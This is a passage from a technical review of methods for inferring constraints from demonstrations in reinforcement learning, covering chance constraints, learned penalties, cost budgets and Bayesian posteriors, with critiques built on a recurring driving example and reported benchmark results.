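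An action is permitted if its risk of entering a forbidden state x is within the threshold ψ(x), regardless of the outcome. A demonstration can therefore enter a forbidden state without contradicting the constraint, provided the risk was within the threshold when the agent acted.

The demonstrations also determine the threshold ψ. Lowering it excludes more actions, which can only raise the likelihood of the demonstrations as long as none of them is ruled out. McPherson and colleagues therefore set ψ(x) to the largest risk of entering x that any demonstrator took. They also add a lower limit so that every state from which x is reachable keeps at least one permitted action.

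Under this rule, the estimate depends on the riskiest action in all the demonstrations. Suppose driving on ice at 30 mph carries a 2% risk of sliding over the line, and driving at 50 mph carries a 10% risk. If the driver chose 30 mph on 999 trips and 50 mph on one, the inferred tolerance is 10%. The method can handle accidental crossings, but a single deliberate crossing with a 95% chance of success would still raise the tolerance to 95%, and the constraint would then exclude almost nothing.

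In McPherson and colleagues' grid test, each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions, so an agent had a 1.4% chance of entering any given neighbouring cell it wasn't heading for. If each of the 100 demonstrations spent two steps next to the same forbidden cell, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of them slipped into it, and a method without chance constraints would then have to conclude that the cell was allowed. McPherson and colleagues' method, which uses chance constraints, found true constraints despite the slips.

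However, the test did not check whether the method can estimate ψ, the level of risk a demonstrator accepts, because McPherson and colleagues fixed this threshold at 0.25 for both the demonstrator and the candidate constraints. An accident had a 1.4% chance of leading into a given cell and a deliberate move had a 90% chance, so any threshold between the two would have separated them equally well. The experiment therefore shows only that the method can distinguish accidents from deliberate moves when their probabilities are this far apart.

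### Chance in continuous environments

Computing V for every state is impossible when states are continuous. Baert and colleagues again use a neural network and sampled trajectories. Their network describes each state-action pair by a set of features φ(s, a), all positive, and the learner maximises reward plus causal entropy while matching the demonstrator's average features. If the learner shows more of a feature than the demonstrator does, the weight λ on that feature rises, and

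c(s, a) = λ · φ(s, a)

becomes a cost that the learner subtracts from its reward.

Baert and colleagues set their budget to zero and describe the result as a hard constraint. But their budget limits the difference in cost between learner and demonstrator, while the budget in the usual definition limits the cost itself. If the demonstrator violated the constraint on 1% of trips, a learner that matched it perfectly would too. The constraint is hard only because they assume that the demonstrations contain no violations, and the learned cost is still a finite penalty fitted to one task.

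Their grid test varied the probability that the agent moved to a random neighbouring cell regardless of its chosen action. As this probability rose, their method earned slightly less reward and violated the constraints slightly more often, while the methods based on ordinary entropy failed. Chou and colleagues' method, which looks for better trajectories, recovered the constraints perfectly without randomness but became unreliable with it. When movement is random, a better trajectory may be one that the demonstrator could not reliably achieve.

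On five simulated robots with no randomness, the results were more mixed. Baert and colleagues report that their method earned more reward and committed fewer violations than competing methods on the half-cheetah, the walker and a balancing pendulum, but had no clear advantage on the ant. The results also depended heavily on the weight given to entropy. The swimming robot violated its constraint on 0.2% of steps with a weight of 0.0001, and on 33% with a weight of 0.00001. Baert and colleagues advise tuning the weight for each environment, which is hard without knowing the true constraint.

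### Safe places marked as forbidden

A driver may cross the line illegally to reach the shorter road, then drive several miles along it legally. The gradient lowers the feasibility of both the crossing and the legal miles after it. No demonstration used the shorter road, so only the regulariser raises their feasibility again. This is harmless for trips that start from the same place as the demonstrations, because banning the whole road has the same effect as banning the crossing. But banning the whole road would also forbid trips that start on it, even though driving there is legal.

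Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, also criticise the gradient because it pushes in opposite directions on states that both the demonstrator and the learner visit. This conflict slows training and can leave demonstrated states marked as forbidden. They observed this with Anwar and colleagues' method when a robot arm had to avoid an obstacle made of two ellipses.

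Their alternative adapts a machine learning approach that trains classifiers on examples of one class plus a mixture of unlabelled data. Demonstrated states are the known safe examples, and states from the learner's trajectories are unlabelled. The method keeps only the learner trajectories that receive more reward than the demonstration from the same starting point, with an adjustable margin for imperfect demonstrators. It labels a state in these trajectories as forbidden if its distance from the nearest demonstrated states exceeds a threshold. It then trains an ordinary classifier on the safe and forbidden states, and reuses the forbidden ones in later rounds so that the network still classifies them as forbidden. A feasibility of 0.5 or less counts as a violation with a cost of 1, and anything higher has a cost of 0, so intermediate values no longer act as soft penalties.

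In one test, a robot arm had to respect speed limits stricter than its physical ones. From 30 demonstrations, Peng and Billard learned a constraint whose overlap with the true one was 0.87, against 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Overlap is the area that the learned and true constraints both forbid, divided by the area that either forbids. The share of steps that broke the true limits fell from 28.1% to 3.5%.

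The method still forbade too much. When the arm had to avoid tall cylinders, the learned constraint covered 94% of the truly forbidden points and the arm broke the rule on fewer than 1% of steps, but only 48% of the points marked as forbidden really were. The distance threshold largely controls this over-restriction, and Peng and Billard describe the threshold as the user's belief about the size of the forbidden region. For the half-cheetah, they set it by guessing that about 80% of the states an unconstrained robot visits are forbidden. The distance rule would also forbid the legal miles of the shorter road, since they are far from anything demonstrated.

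### Learning without unsafe data

All the neural methods described so far let the learner break the rule during training, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a real road. Zhang and colleagues use only safe demonstrations. They use two kinds of evidence to learn a constraint function ĉ(s, a), which is at most 0 where an action is permitted.

One approach uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions to place the constraint boundary where the demonstrator stopped even though going further would have brought a gain. Zhang and colleagues apply these conditions to one step at a time because enforcing them over whole trajectories made training unstable.

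The other kind of evidence comes from counterfactuals, which are synthetic trajectories with higher predicted reward than the demonstrated ones. The method takes 24 consecutive steps of a demonstration, changes the actions at random and uses the learned model of the environment to predict the result. It then compares the predicted reward, including an estimate of what the agent could still get afterwards, with that of the original actions. If the altered version has the higher reward, training pushes the average of ĉ along it above zero.

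Zhang and colleagues prove that Chou and colleagues' inference from better trajectories also holds for these short stretches if the predictions are exact. With approximate predictions, between 92% and 100% of the selected trajectories on five simulated robots still contained a real violation. The length of the stretch mattered for rules about position. On the half-cheetah, none of the selected trajectories violated the rule at the first step, but 83% violated it at the last.

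The main comparison was with ICSDICE, a 2024 method by Quan and colleagues that also needs a data set of possibly unsafe behaviour. In four two-dimensional mazes, the average overlap with the true constraint rose from 0.425 to 0.707. Zhang and colleagues marked 15% of the maze as forbidden for every method, so this score measures whether the forbidden region is in the right place but not whether it is the right size. On the five robots, the number of violations fell by 35% to 97%.

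A separate test measured size by calculating what share of 200,000 recorded steps, a mix of safe and unsafe behaviour, each version of the constraint would permit.

| Robot and rule | True constraint | Counterfactuals only | Optimality conditions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, forward speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% |
| Ant, joint speeds | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% |
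| Half-cheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% |
| Walker, forward speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% |

Counterfactuals alone ranked states well by how likely they were to be forbidden, but made the boundary so strict that nothing was permitted. The optimality conditions alone were too permissive on four of the five robots. Combining the two came closest to the true constraint on average, but still permitted less than it did in every case, and only about half as much on the hopper.

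As with Chou and colleagues' integer program, neither kind of evidence helps determine whether the rule is absolute. Also, if a driver overlooked a small permitted improvement, such as a better line through a bend, the model will find it and the method will wrongly count it as a violation. Peng and Billard can widen their margin to allow for this, but Zhang and colleagues keep every counterfactual with a higher predicted reward, however small the gain.

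## From 2021: rules with a price or a budget

If a driver crosses the line on 18 trips in a thousand, an analyst using a hard-constraint method must either drop the rule or delete those trips. Two groups of researchers instead kept such trips and modelled the rule as soft. Glazier and colleagues learn a penalty for each violation, in the same units as the reward. Gaurav and colleagues learn a cost whose average total must stay within a budget.

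### A penalty learned as a difference

Glazier and colleagues call their method MESC-IRL, for maximum entropy inverse soft-constraint reinforcement learning. It describes each step by a list of features φ and assumes the reward is a weighted sum of them. On the 9-by-9 grid that Scobee and Sastry used, the list has 92 entries: one for each of the 81 cells, one for each of the eight moves, and three for the colour of a cell (blue, green or none).

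The analyst knows the nominal weights ω_N. If ω_C stands for the weights that explain the demonstrator's behaviour, the penalties are the difference between the two:

ω_R = ω_N − ω_C.

Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning finds ω_C by comparing the average features in the demonstrations with those the model expects. Since ω_N is fixed, raising a penalty lowers the corresponding entry of ω_C by the same amount, which reverses the sign of the gradient:

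∇L = (average features the model expects) − (average features in the demonstrations).

The penalty on a feature therefore rises as long as the model predicts more of it than the demonstrations contain. Suppose the temptation to cross the line is 1 and the driver crosses on 1.8% of trips. With no penalty, the model predicts crossings on 73% of trips, so the gradient is 0.71. The gradient reaches zero at a penalty of 5, where the model also predicts 1.8%, so the driver's occasional crossings determine the size of the penalty.

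If the driver never crosses, raising the penalty always raises the likelihood, so the estimate keeps growing and its final value depends on when training stops. With a step size of 0.1, the penalty passes 5 after about 600 steps and 10 after about 81,000.

A model can also reproduce the recorded behaviour with a penalty of the wrong size. The formal definition rules out negative penalties, but the gradient alone does not enforce this. If each road has its own feature, as each cell does on the grid, training that starts from zero gives crossing a penalty of 2.5 and the permitted road a negative penalty, or bonus, of 2.5. The gap is still 5, so the model reproduces the recorded trips. But if the driver later chooses between crossing and a third road without a bonus, at a temptation of 3, the model predicts crossings on 62% of trips, while a driver with the true penalty of 5 would cross on 12%.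 Holding penalties at or above zero removes the problem in this example.

MESC-IRL also accounts for accidental violations. In most of the tests, each action had a 10% chance of being replaced by a random one. If all eight moves are equally likely, an agent next to a forbidden cell slips into it about 1.25% of the time. The model's predictions include the same slips, so they cancel in the gradient and do not lower the penalty.

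### From penalties to probabilities

To compare their results with those of hard-constraint methods, Glazier and colleagues convert each penalty w into a number ζ between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the probability that a step is forbidden. (In Anwar and colleagues' feasibility function, ζ has the opposite meaning, with high values for permitted actions.) The conversion is

ζ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w − σ)/σ)), where σ = √((σ_N² + σ_C²)/2).

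Here σ_N is the standard deviation of the nominal rewards, and σ_C is the standard deviation of the rewards after subtracting the learned penalties. The pooled value σ is the unit for measuring penalties.

| Penalty, in units of σ | ζ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 1.4 | 0.60 |
| 1.85 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.88 |

A step with no penalty still gets a ζ of 0.27. Glazier and colleagues suggest using ζ to judge how confident an analyst can be in a constraint, but the formula does not include the number of demonstrations. Ten trips and a thousand trips give the same ζ if they lead to the same penalties.

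Because σ includes the learned penalties, the score for one rule depends on the penalties for the others. Suppose the nominal rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and a rule with a penalty of 5 applies to 5% of steps, regardless of their nominal reward. That rule's ζ is 0.95. If a second rule with a penalty of 500 applies to another 5% of steps, σ rises from 1.3 to 77, and the first rule's ζ falls to 0.28. The driver is still just as reluctant to break the first rule, but its score now barely differs from that of a harmless step.

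Very large penalties are also hard to tell apart. If only one rule applies to 5% of steps, penalties of 50 and 5,000 both give a ζ of 0.996, because σ grows almost in proportion to the penalty. Even an unlimited penalty would not bring ζ to 1. A cut-off on ζ therefore selects penalties that are large compared with the spread of rewards, but it does not test whether a demonstrator would refuse to break the rule however large the reward.

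### What the experiments tested

The first experiment used Scobee and Sastry's grid, with hard constraints and no randomness. Glazier and colleagues treated every feature with ζ of at least 0.6 as a hard constraint and averaged the results over ten independent sets of demonstrations. MESC-IRL did better than the best version of Scobee and Sastry's search with few demonstrations, and about as well with more.

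In *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) chose a cut-off of 0.6 after trying several on this grid. They explain that a cut-off of 0.7 gave fewer false constraints but matched the demonstrated behaviour less well, because it marked too few states as forbidden. They add that the cut-off serves only to allow the comparison, and that a working system would not need it.

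For the soft constraints, they generated random grids with the start and goal at least eight moves apart, six blue cells, six green cells and six constrained cells. They again used ten sets of 100 demonstrations, with and without random action failures. A false positive was an unconstrained feature whose estimated ζ exceeded its true ζ by more than a tolerance. The best results came with a tolerance of 0.2, when the method almost never added a false constraint. This tolerance is fairly lenient, since an unconstrained cell with an estimated penalty of 0.8σ has a ζ of 0.45 instead of 0.27 and is not counted as a false positive.

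In 2021 they also reported that the method rarely underestimated real constraints. The 2022 paper leaves this measure out because it can be very misleading. Demonstrations contain little information about rules that nobody had a reason to break, which is also why Scobee and Sastry's search missed the ban on a diagonal move.

Glazier and colleagues also tested whether learned penalties help on a new grid. They learned penalties from 50 demonstrations on one grid, then moved the start, the goal, the coloured cells and the constrained cells. Averaged over 50 random grids, a learner that began with the old penalties and received 50 new demonstrations earned more reward, and matched the demonstrations better, than one that began from scratch. This suggests that penalties on colours and moves can carry over. But the learner could correct the old penalties using the new demonstrations, so the test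 doesn't show how well they would have worked unchanged.

Both papers present MESC-IRL as a method for hard and soft constraints. It can fit demonstrations of either kind, but the experiments did not test whether it can distinguish the two, because no grid contained both. An illustration in the papers shows a grid whose constraints have different costs, but in all the experiments with soft constraints, every constraint had the same cost, 50.

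A penalty of 50 is also very large for these grids. A straight move has a cost of 4 and a diagonal one about 5.7, so entering a constrained cell lowers the total cost only if it saves more than 12 straight moves. With a few constrained cells on a 9-by-9 grid, a detour usually adds far fewer moves than that. The demonstrators therefore had little reason to break a rule deliberately, and most violations would have been mistakes. A test of soft constraints would need demonstrators who sometimes found a violation worth the penalty.

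### Combining the penalty with the goal

Glazier and colleagues then asked how an agent should use the learned penalties. They computed one policy that ignores the constraints and another that accounts for the penalties, and compared three ways of combining the two policies. The simplest always takes the action with the highest value under either policy. The second averages the policies' action probabilities, using weights that the designer chooses.

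The third uses multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of how people deliberate. At each moment the agent attends to either the goal-seeking policy or the constrained one, chosen at random with probability proportional to the designer's weights. It compares the available actions using that policy's probabilities and adds the result to a running preference for each action. When deliberation ends, it takes the action with the strongest preference.

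This model can reproduce choices that a weighted average of the two policies cannot. Suppose the goal-seeking policy gives three actions probabilities of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, and the constrained policy gives them 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. People tend to prefer the middle option in such cases, which psychologists call the compromise effect. Under any weighted average, the middle action has probability 1/3 and at least one of the others has 1/3 or more, so the middle action is never the single most likely choice.

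On 100 random grids, the deliberating agent took shorter paths, broke fewer constraints and received lower penalties than the averaging agent. Part of this advantage may have little to do with human-like choice. When all the weight is on one policy, the deliberating agent always takes that policy's best action, while the averaging agent still picks actions at random according to their probabilities and sometimes makes a poor move. The demonstrations came from a computed optimal policy, and Glazier and colleagues left experiments with people to future work.

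The combination also changes the effect of the learned penalty. A policy trained on the reward minus a penalty already balances the rule against the goal, so averaging it with a policy that ignores the rule discounts the penalty a second time. In the two-route example, giving equal weight to the constrained driver (1.8% crossings) and the goal-seeking one (73%) produces a driver who crosses on 37% of trips, about twenty times as often as the demonstrator. In the experiments, the behaviour of both combined agents also moved further from the demonstrations as the weight on the constrained policy fell.

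### Learning a cost under a budget

Gaurav and colleagues do not estimate a price. They look for a cost function c that explains the demonstrations under a budget ε. To describe the method, let J(π, f) be the average total of a function f on trips under policy π, and let E be the demonstrator's policy. The method starts with an empty list of policies Π and alternates between two steps:

1. Find the policy π with the highest J(π, r) for which J(π, c) ≤ ε, and add it to Π.
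2. Find the cost function c that makes the smallest J(π, c) in Π as large as possible, while keeping J(E, c) ≤ ε.

The first step is ordinary reinforcement learning under a budget. The second raises the cost of the policies the learner has found so far, concentrating on the one with the lowest cost, while keeping the demonstrator within the budget. Each policy that differs from the demonstrator's eventually exceeds the budget, and the learner has to find another.

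Gaurav and colleagues prove that this procedure ends with a policy that generates the same trips as the demonstrator's. They assume that rewards are never negative, that the number of possible policies is finite, and that no other policy earns exactly the demonstrator's average reward. The first assumption is harmless because adding a constant to every reward does not change which policy is best. They justify the second by noting that a computer stores a policy's parameters with finite precision.

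The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the procedure stops at a policy that differs from the demonstrator's. The demonstrator's policy was always within the budget, so every policy that the learner preferred to it must earn more reward. Now consider the cost function

ĉ(s, a) = ε r(s, a) / J(E, r),

which is the reward multiplied by a constant. It gives the demonstrator a total cost of exactly ε and every policy in the list a higher one. The second step could therefore have pushed the whole list over the budget. But the last policy in the list was within the budget, so the procedure cannot have stopped there.

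The theorem guarantees that the learner can match the demonstrator's behaviour in one task, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner finds the right constraint. The cost function in the proof contains no information about any rule except how much reward the demonstrator earned. Suppose the permitted road is worth 1, crossing is worth 2, and the driver crosses on 10% of trips. With a budget of 0.11, a cost of 0.1 for the permitted road and 0.2 for crossing reproduces this behaviour exactly. If a legal bypass worth 3 then opened, the same function would give it a cost of 0.3. A learner choosing between the bypass and the permitted road could then use the bypass on at most 5% of trips.

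### What the practical version gives up

In practice, the analyst has recorded trips instead of the demonstrator's policy, and the list of policies can grow long. It is also hard to find the cost function that maximises a minimum over the whole list. Gaurav and colleagues therefore maximise the average cost over a mixture of the learned policies. This removes the guarantee of convergence, because the average can rise while one policy's cost stays low. They report that the algorithm still converged in their experiments.

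A neural network computes the cost of each step, and training minimises

−J(mixture, c) + λ max(0, J(E, c) − ε),

with λ fixed at 15. The second term is zero as long as the demonstrations are within the budget. Gaurav and colleagues first considered a Lagrangian version, which adjusts λ during training, but it oscillated, and a growing share of the demonstrations ended up over the limit.

As with the feasibility network, training pulls in opposite directions wherever the learner's trips overlap with the demonstrator's. To reduce this conflict, the algorithm estimates how common each state-action pair is in the demonstrations, then gives more weight to policies and trips with many steps unusual for the demonstrator. When Gaurav and colleagues removed both the mixture and these weights, training on one of the grids diverged or cycled. Removing only the weights made a smaller difference.

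### Results on small tasks and robots

Gaurav and colleagues used two 7-by-7 grids, two versions of a task in which a cart balances a pole, and the ant and half-cheetah robots. In one version of the cart task, the cart had to stay to the right of a given position. In the other, it could not push further outwards near either end of the track. For the robots, they moved the forbidden boundary from −3 to −1, which made the task harder.

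They compared their method with Anwar and colleagues' feasibility network and with the imitation-based method that Anwar and colleagues had used as a baseline. The table gives the mean squared difference between the learned and true cost functions, averaged over five training runs. Lower is better.

| Task | Imitation-based method | Feasibility network | Budget method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
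| Grid B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Cart, stay right | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Cart, stay in the middle | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Ant | 0.17 | 0.41 | 0.07 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The budget method had the lowest error on every task. It also came closest to the demonstrator's pattern of visited states and actions on five of the six. On the sixth, the half-cheetah, the feasibility network's average distance from the demonstrator was 7.5, compared with 10.2 for the budget method. Gaurav and colleagues suggest that their learner found a good constraint but not the best policy under it.

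The comparison on the carts was slightly uneven because some runs started inside the costly region, where even a careful demonstrator incurred some cost before leaving. The budget method allowed for this with budgets of 50 and 30, while the feasibility network had a budget of zero and assumed demonstrations without violations. Gaurav and colleagues also note that the network may need more careful tuning for each task.

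In a version of grid A where moves could randomly slip, the error fell from 0.08 with no slips to 0.02 when 10% of moves slipped, then rose to 0.03 at 30% and 0.08 at 50%. Their explanation is that occasional slips make the agents visit more states, which shows more of the constraint, while frequent slips make the demonstrations too noisy. They also applied the method to recorded highway driving, where nobody knows the true cost function.

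### The analyst sets the budget

The method learns the cost function but not the budget. Gaurav and colleagues argue that fixing the budget does not limit which constraints the method can represent, because multiplying both the cost and the budget by the same number leaves the constraint unchanged. As they say in a footnote, this holds if costs can take any value. But their network can only produce costs between 0 and 1, so it cannot make up for a budget that is too large by raising the costs.

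The table shows the results of the exact two-step procedure in the two-route example, for drivers who cross on 10% of trips and drivers who never cross, with costs limited to between 0 and 1.

| Demonstrator crosses | Budget | Learned cost of crossing | Learned cost of the permitted road | Learner crosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 10% |
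| 10% | 0.2 | 1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Never | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | Never |

Budgets of 0.05 and 0.1 describe the same constraint on different scales. At 0.2, crossing already has the highest possible cost, so the procedure must also assign a cost to the permitted road to use up the remaining budget. Similarly, when Gaurav and colleagues raised the budget on their grids from 0.99 to 2.99 and 5.99, high costs spread to more states and the error increased.

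If the budget is zero and the driver sometimes crosses, the method removes the rule altogether, as the hard-constraint methods do. The convergence theorem does not cover this case because its proof needs a budget above zero.

The last row describes a driver who never crosses and may well have an absolute rule. The procedure matches this behaviour by making ordinary trips use the whole budget. If a permitted road with no learned cost later becomes available, the same constraint lets the learner cross on 10% of trips. This allowance comes entirely from the analyst's choice of budget, and nothing in the demonstrations supports it.

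The experiments did not test whether a method could discover the budget. For the synthetic and robot tasks, Gaurav and colleagues trained the demonstrators under a known cost function and made sure their average cost stayed within the budget later given to the learner. On the grids, they set the budget to 0.99, intending to exclude every cell with a cost of 1. This works if the agent takes the same route every time, but an agent that varies its route could enter one such cell on 99% of trips and still be within the budget.

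*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) still describes the budget as "fixed and given", and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* relies on a user-defined cost threshold.

Gaurav also extends the method to a limit on how often a trip may go over the budget:

P(total cost of a trip ≤ ε) ≥ δ.

With δ = 1, no trip may exceed the budget, so the constraint is hard. If three trips use 2, 2 and 5 units of energy, two of the three stay within a budget of 3 units, which satisfies δ = 0.6 but not δ = 0.7. An average cost of at most ε(1 − δ) is enough to guarantee the condition, so an analyst could reuse the original method with a smaller budget. But that budget is very strict, because ensuring this way that 90% of trips stay within 3 units would require an average of no more than 0.3. In Gaurav's experiments,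 learning the new kind of limit directly gave more accurate and less conservative constraints. The designer still has to choose δ in advance, and the right value may differ between environments.

### The same trips under a price and a budget

The two methods can fit the same record but make different predictions about the next one. At a temptation of 1, a driver who crosses on 1.8% of trips fits either a penalty of 5 or a cost of 1 per crossing with a budget of 0.018. The size of the temptation affects only the penalty. If the temptation had been 8, the budget method would have learned the same cost, because that cost depends only on whether crossing increases the driver's reward and how often the driver crosses.

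Gaurav argues that constraints transfer better than negative rewards, because a penalty that keeps an agent out of an unsafe state in one environment may be too small in another where the gains are larger. At a temptation of 8, the penalty model predicts crossings on 95% of trips and the budget model on 1.8%. The budget is the better choice if the state is unsafe whatever the gain, but the penalty model's prediction is correct for a driver who crosses only when enough is at stake, such as when taking an injured passenger to hospital.

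## From 2021: Bayesian estimates of constraints

Every method so far returns a single answer, such as a set of bans or a list of penalties. After the driver's ten trips in the three-road example, pure maximum likelihood bans both the crossing and the farm track, while Scobee and Sastry's greedy search bans only the crossing. The likelihoods are 1 and 0.62, respectively, but neither result shows how well the other set fits.

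Bayesian inference keeps both. It starts with a prior probability for each set of constraints C and multiplies it by the likelihood:

P(C | demonstrations) = P(demonstrations | C) × P(C) / P(demonstrations).

The result is called the posterior. If all four sets are equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability is 62% for banning both roads, 38% for banning only the crossing, and almost zero for the other two. The analyst can therefore be nearly certain that the crossing is forbidden, but much less sure about the farm track.

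A single best estimate becomes less likely to be correct as the number of uncertain constraints grows. If each of ten roads is independently forbidden with a probability of 60%, the most probable set of constraints forbids all ten, but it has only a 0.6% chance of being correct.

### Yes-or-no indicators and a penalty

Researchers had already applied this approach to rewards. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to 2007 work by Ramachandran and Amir. *Inferring Task Goals and Constraints using Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also infers constraints. It divides one demonstration into subtasks and finds constraints that may apply to only part of the demonstration, such as keeping a robot's gripper aligned with an axis.

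*Bayesian Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, which Papadimitriou, Brown and Anwar presented at a workshop in 2021, gave a Bayesian version of the problem with a known reward. Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) presented the full version, BICRL, in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, BICRL gives each state an indicator C(s), which is 1 if the state is constrained and 0 otherwise, and estimates the indicators and a penalty w together.

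The likelihood uses McPherson and colleagues' causal-entropy model:

P(demonstration | C, w) ∝ Πₜ exp(Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)).

Q and V depend on C and w because constrained states change the rewards the agent expects. Each recorded action contributes its own factor, so Papadimitriou and colleagues can also use incomplete trajectories or even isolated state-action pairs.

How the penalty enters this formula determines whether the constraints are hard or soft. In the survey's version, the penalty parameter multiplies the logarithm of a second indicator, which is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. Taken literally, this is an absolute ban, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity and multiplying it by any positive penalty leaves it unchanged. But then the demonstrations would contain no information about the penalty, which the survey lists among the quantities BICRL estimates.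 A finite penalty makes more sense, with the agent receiving r(s, a) − w C(s). *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models* (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024) uses this form in a method that learns from preferences between demonstrations, and calls the constraints "soft".

Because the penalty is finite, one careless trip lowers the probability of a rule without reducing it to zero, which helps explain how a method of this kind can learn from suboptimal demonstrations. But the model uses one penalty for all constrained states, so it cannot represent a driver who minds crossing a solid line much more than clipping a kerb. Papadimitriou and Brown count BICRL among the methods that cannot infer constraints of different severity.

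### Sampling the possible rules

A grid with 81 cells has about 2.4 × 10²⁴ possible sets of constrained states, far too many to evaluate one by one. BICRL instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to another and visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. The algorithm that Papadimitriou and Brown later used shows how such a loop works. With states as the possible constraints and a single shared penalty, it would run as follows:

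1. Start with random indicators and a random penalty.
2. Propose a small change, by either flipping one state's indicator or adding a random amount to the penalty.
3. Compute the likelihood of the demonstrations under the new candidate.
4. If the likelihood is at least as high as before, accept the change. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old one.
5. Return to step 2.

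This version assumes a flat prior. With any other prior, step 4 compares likelihood times prior.

In the three-road example with absolute bans, suppose the chain currently forbids only the crossing. A proposal to ban the farm track as well raises the likelihood from 0.62 to 1, so the chain always accepts it. It accepts the reverse change 62% of the time. In the long run, therefore, both roads are forbidden in about 62% of the chain's steps and only the crossing in 38%, which matches the posterior. The share of steps in which a state's indicator is 1 estimates the probability that the state is constrained.

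Each new candidate changes the agent's reward, so the algorithm has to work out the agent's behaviour again before computing the likelihood. A run of 10,000 proposals on the 81-cell grid would solve the planning problem 10,000 times but try to flip each indicator only about 120 times. Papadimitriou and colleagues reduce the computation with a hierarchical version, which infers constraints in parts of the environment and then combines them. Liu and colleagues say that extending BICRL to continuous states remains an open problem.

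The survey also describes BICRL as using the posterior from one run as the prior for the next. This is sound if each run uses new demonstrations. Using the same ten trips twice would raise the probability that the farm track is forbidden from 62% to 73% without any new evidence.

Papadimitriou and colleagues designed BICRL to handle clean data, suboptimal demonstrations and random environments. They report that it infers constraints more accurately than earlier methods and that this leads to safer policies. They also propose using the posterior to choose which demonstrations to request. In the three-road case, a trip on a day when the permitted road is closed could be more informative than ten ordinary trips, because a driver who then takes the farm track shows that it is open.

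### What a probability of 0.95 means

Suppose the posterior probability that crossing the line is constrained is 0.95. The driver then probably incurs a penalty for crossing, but whether any reward would persuade the driver to cross depends on the size of that penalty.

The probability that a rule exists can be almost independent of the size of its penalty. With a temptation of 1 and a prior probability of 50% that there is a rule, three trips on the permitted road raise that probability to 98.0% if the penalty would be 5, and to 98.1% if the rule would be absolute. More trips would push both figures towards 100%, so one can be nearly certain that a rule exists even if the driver would often break it for a gain of 8.

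Violations don't necessarily lower the indicator's probability either. If a driver crosses on 18 of 1,000 trips at a temptation of 1, the analyst can be practically certain that a penalty exists, because a driver without one would cross on about 731. The crossings help the analyst estimate the size of the penalty.

To predict behaviour, an analyst has to average over both possibilities. With a 95% chance of a penalty of 5 and a 5% chance of no rule, the predicted rate of crossing at a temptation of 1 is

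0.95 × 1.8% + 0.05 × 73% = 5.4%.

About two thirds of this comes from the small chance that there is no rule. At a temptation of 8, the predicted rate is 95.5%, and nearly all of it comes from drivers who have a rule but find the gain large enough to justify breaking it.

Replacing the distribution with an average penalty loses this distinction. A 50% chance of a penalty of 10 and a certain penalty of 5 have the same average, but at a temptation of 1, the expected share of trips with a crossing is 37% in the first case and 1.8% in the second. More demonstrations can also reduce uncertainty about a rule, but they do not make a soft rule harder. A single crossing lowers the probability of the uncertain rule from 50% to about 0.02%, while the estimate of a penalty already known to be 5 stays the same.

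When nobody breaks the rule, the posterior for the penalty depends heavily on the prior. Suppose the analyst is certain that a penalty exists and initially considers every value from 0 to 20 equally likely. After ten trips without a crossing at a temptation of 1, the posterior mean is about 12. If the prior extends to 100, the same trips give a mean of about 52. The survey describes BICRL's starting prior as uninformative, but even a flat prior needs an upper limit, and that limit can determine the estimate.

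If the driver optimises perfectly, the posterior has a sharp step, because one trip on the permitted road rules out every penalty below the temptation and leaves the relative probabilities of all larger penalties unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) finds step-like posteriors for a similar reason in a problem with linear constraints, where many values of the unknown parameter lead to the same decision.

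### A distribution for every action

Sampling whole sets of constraints is impractical for robots with continuous states. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced VICRL, a variational method that trains a neural network to approximate the posterior. For each state-action pair, the network outputs a Beta distribution over feasibility values φ between 0 and 1, rather than a single value. The distribution has two positive parameters, α and β, and its mean is α / (α + β).

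The feasibility φ describes how permissible an action is, and the spread of the distribution describes how uncertain the analyst is about φ. Several very different distributions have a mean of 0.5:

| Distribution | Standard deviation | Chance that φ is below 0.1 | Chance that φ is between 0.4 and 0.6 | Mean after ten observations of "permitted" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.29 | 10% | 20% | 0.92 |
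| Beta(50, 50) | 0.05 | Almost 0 | 96% | 0.55 |
| Beta(0.1, 0.1) | 0.46 | 41% | 4% | 0.99 |

Beta(1, 1) makes every feasibility equally likely, so it represents ignorance. Beta(50, 50) represents confidence that the action is about half permissible. In the maximum-entropy likelihood, φ = 0.5 is equivalent to a penalty of about 0.7, which is a very soft rule. Beta(0.1, 0.1) puts most of its probability near 0 or 1, which suits an analyst who believes the action is either freely permitted or almost entirely forbidden but doesn't know which.

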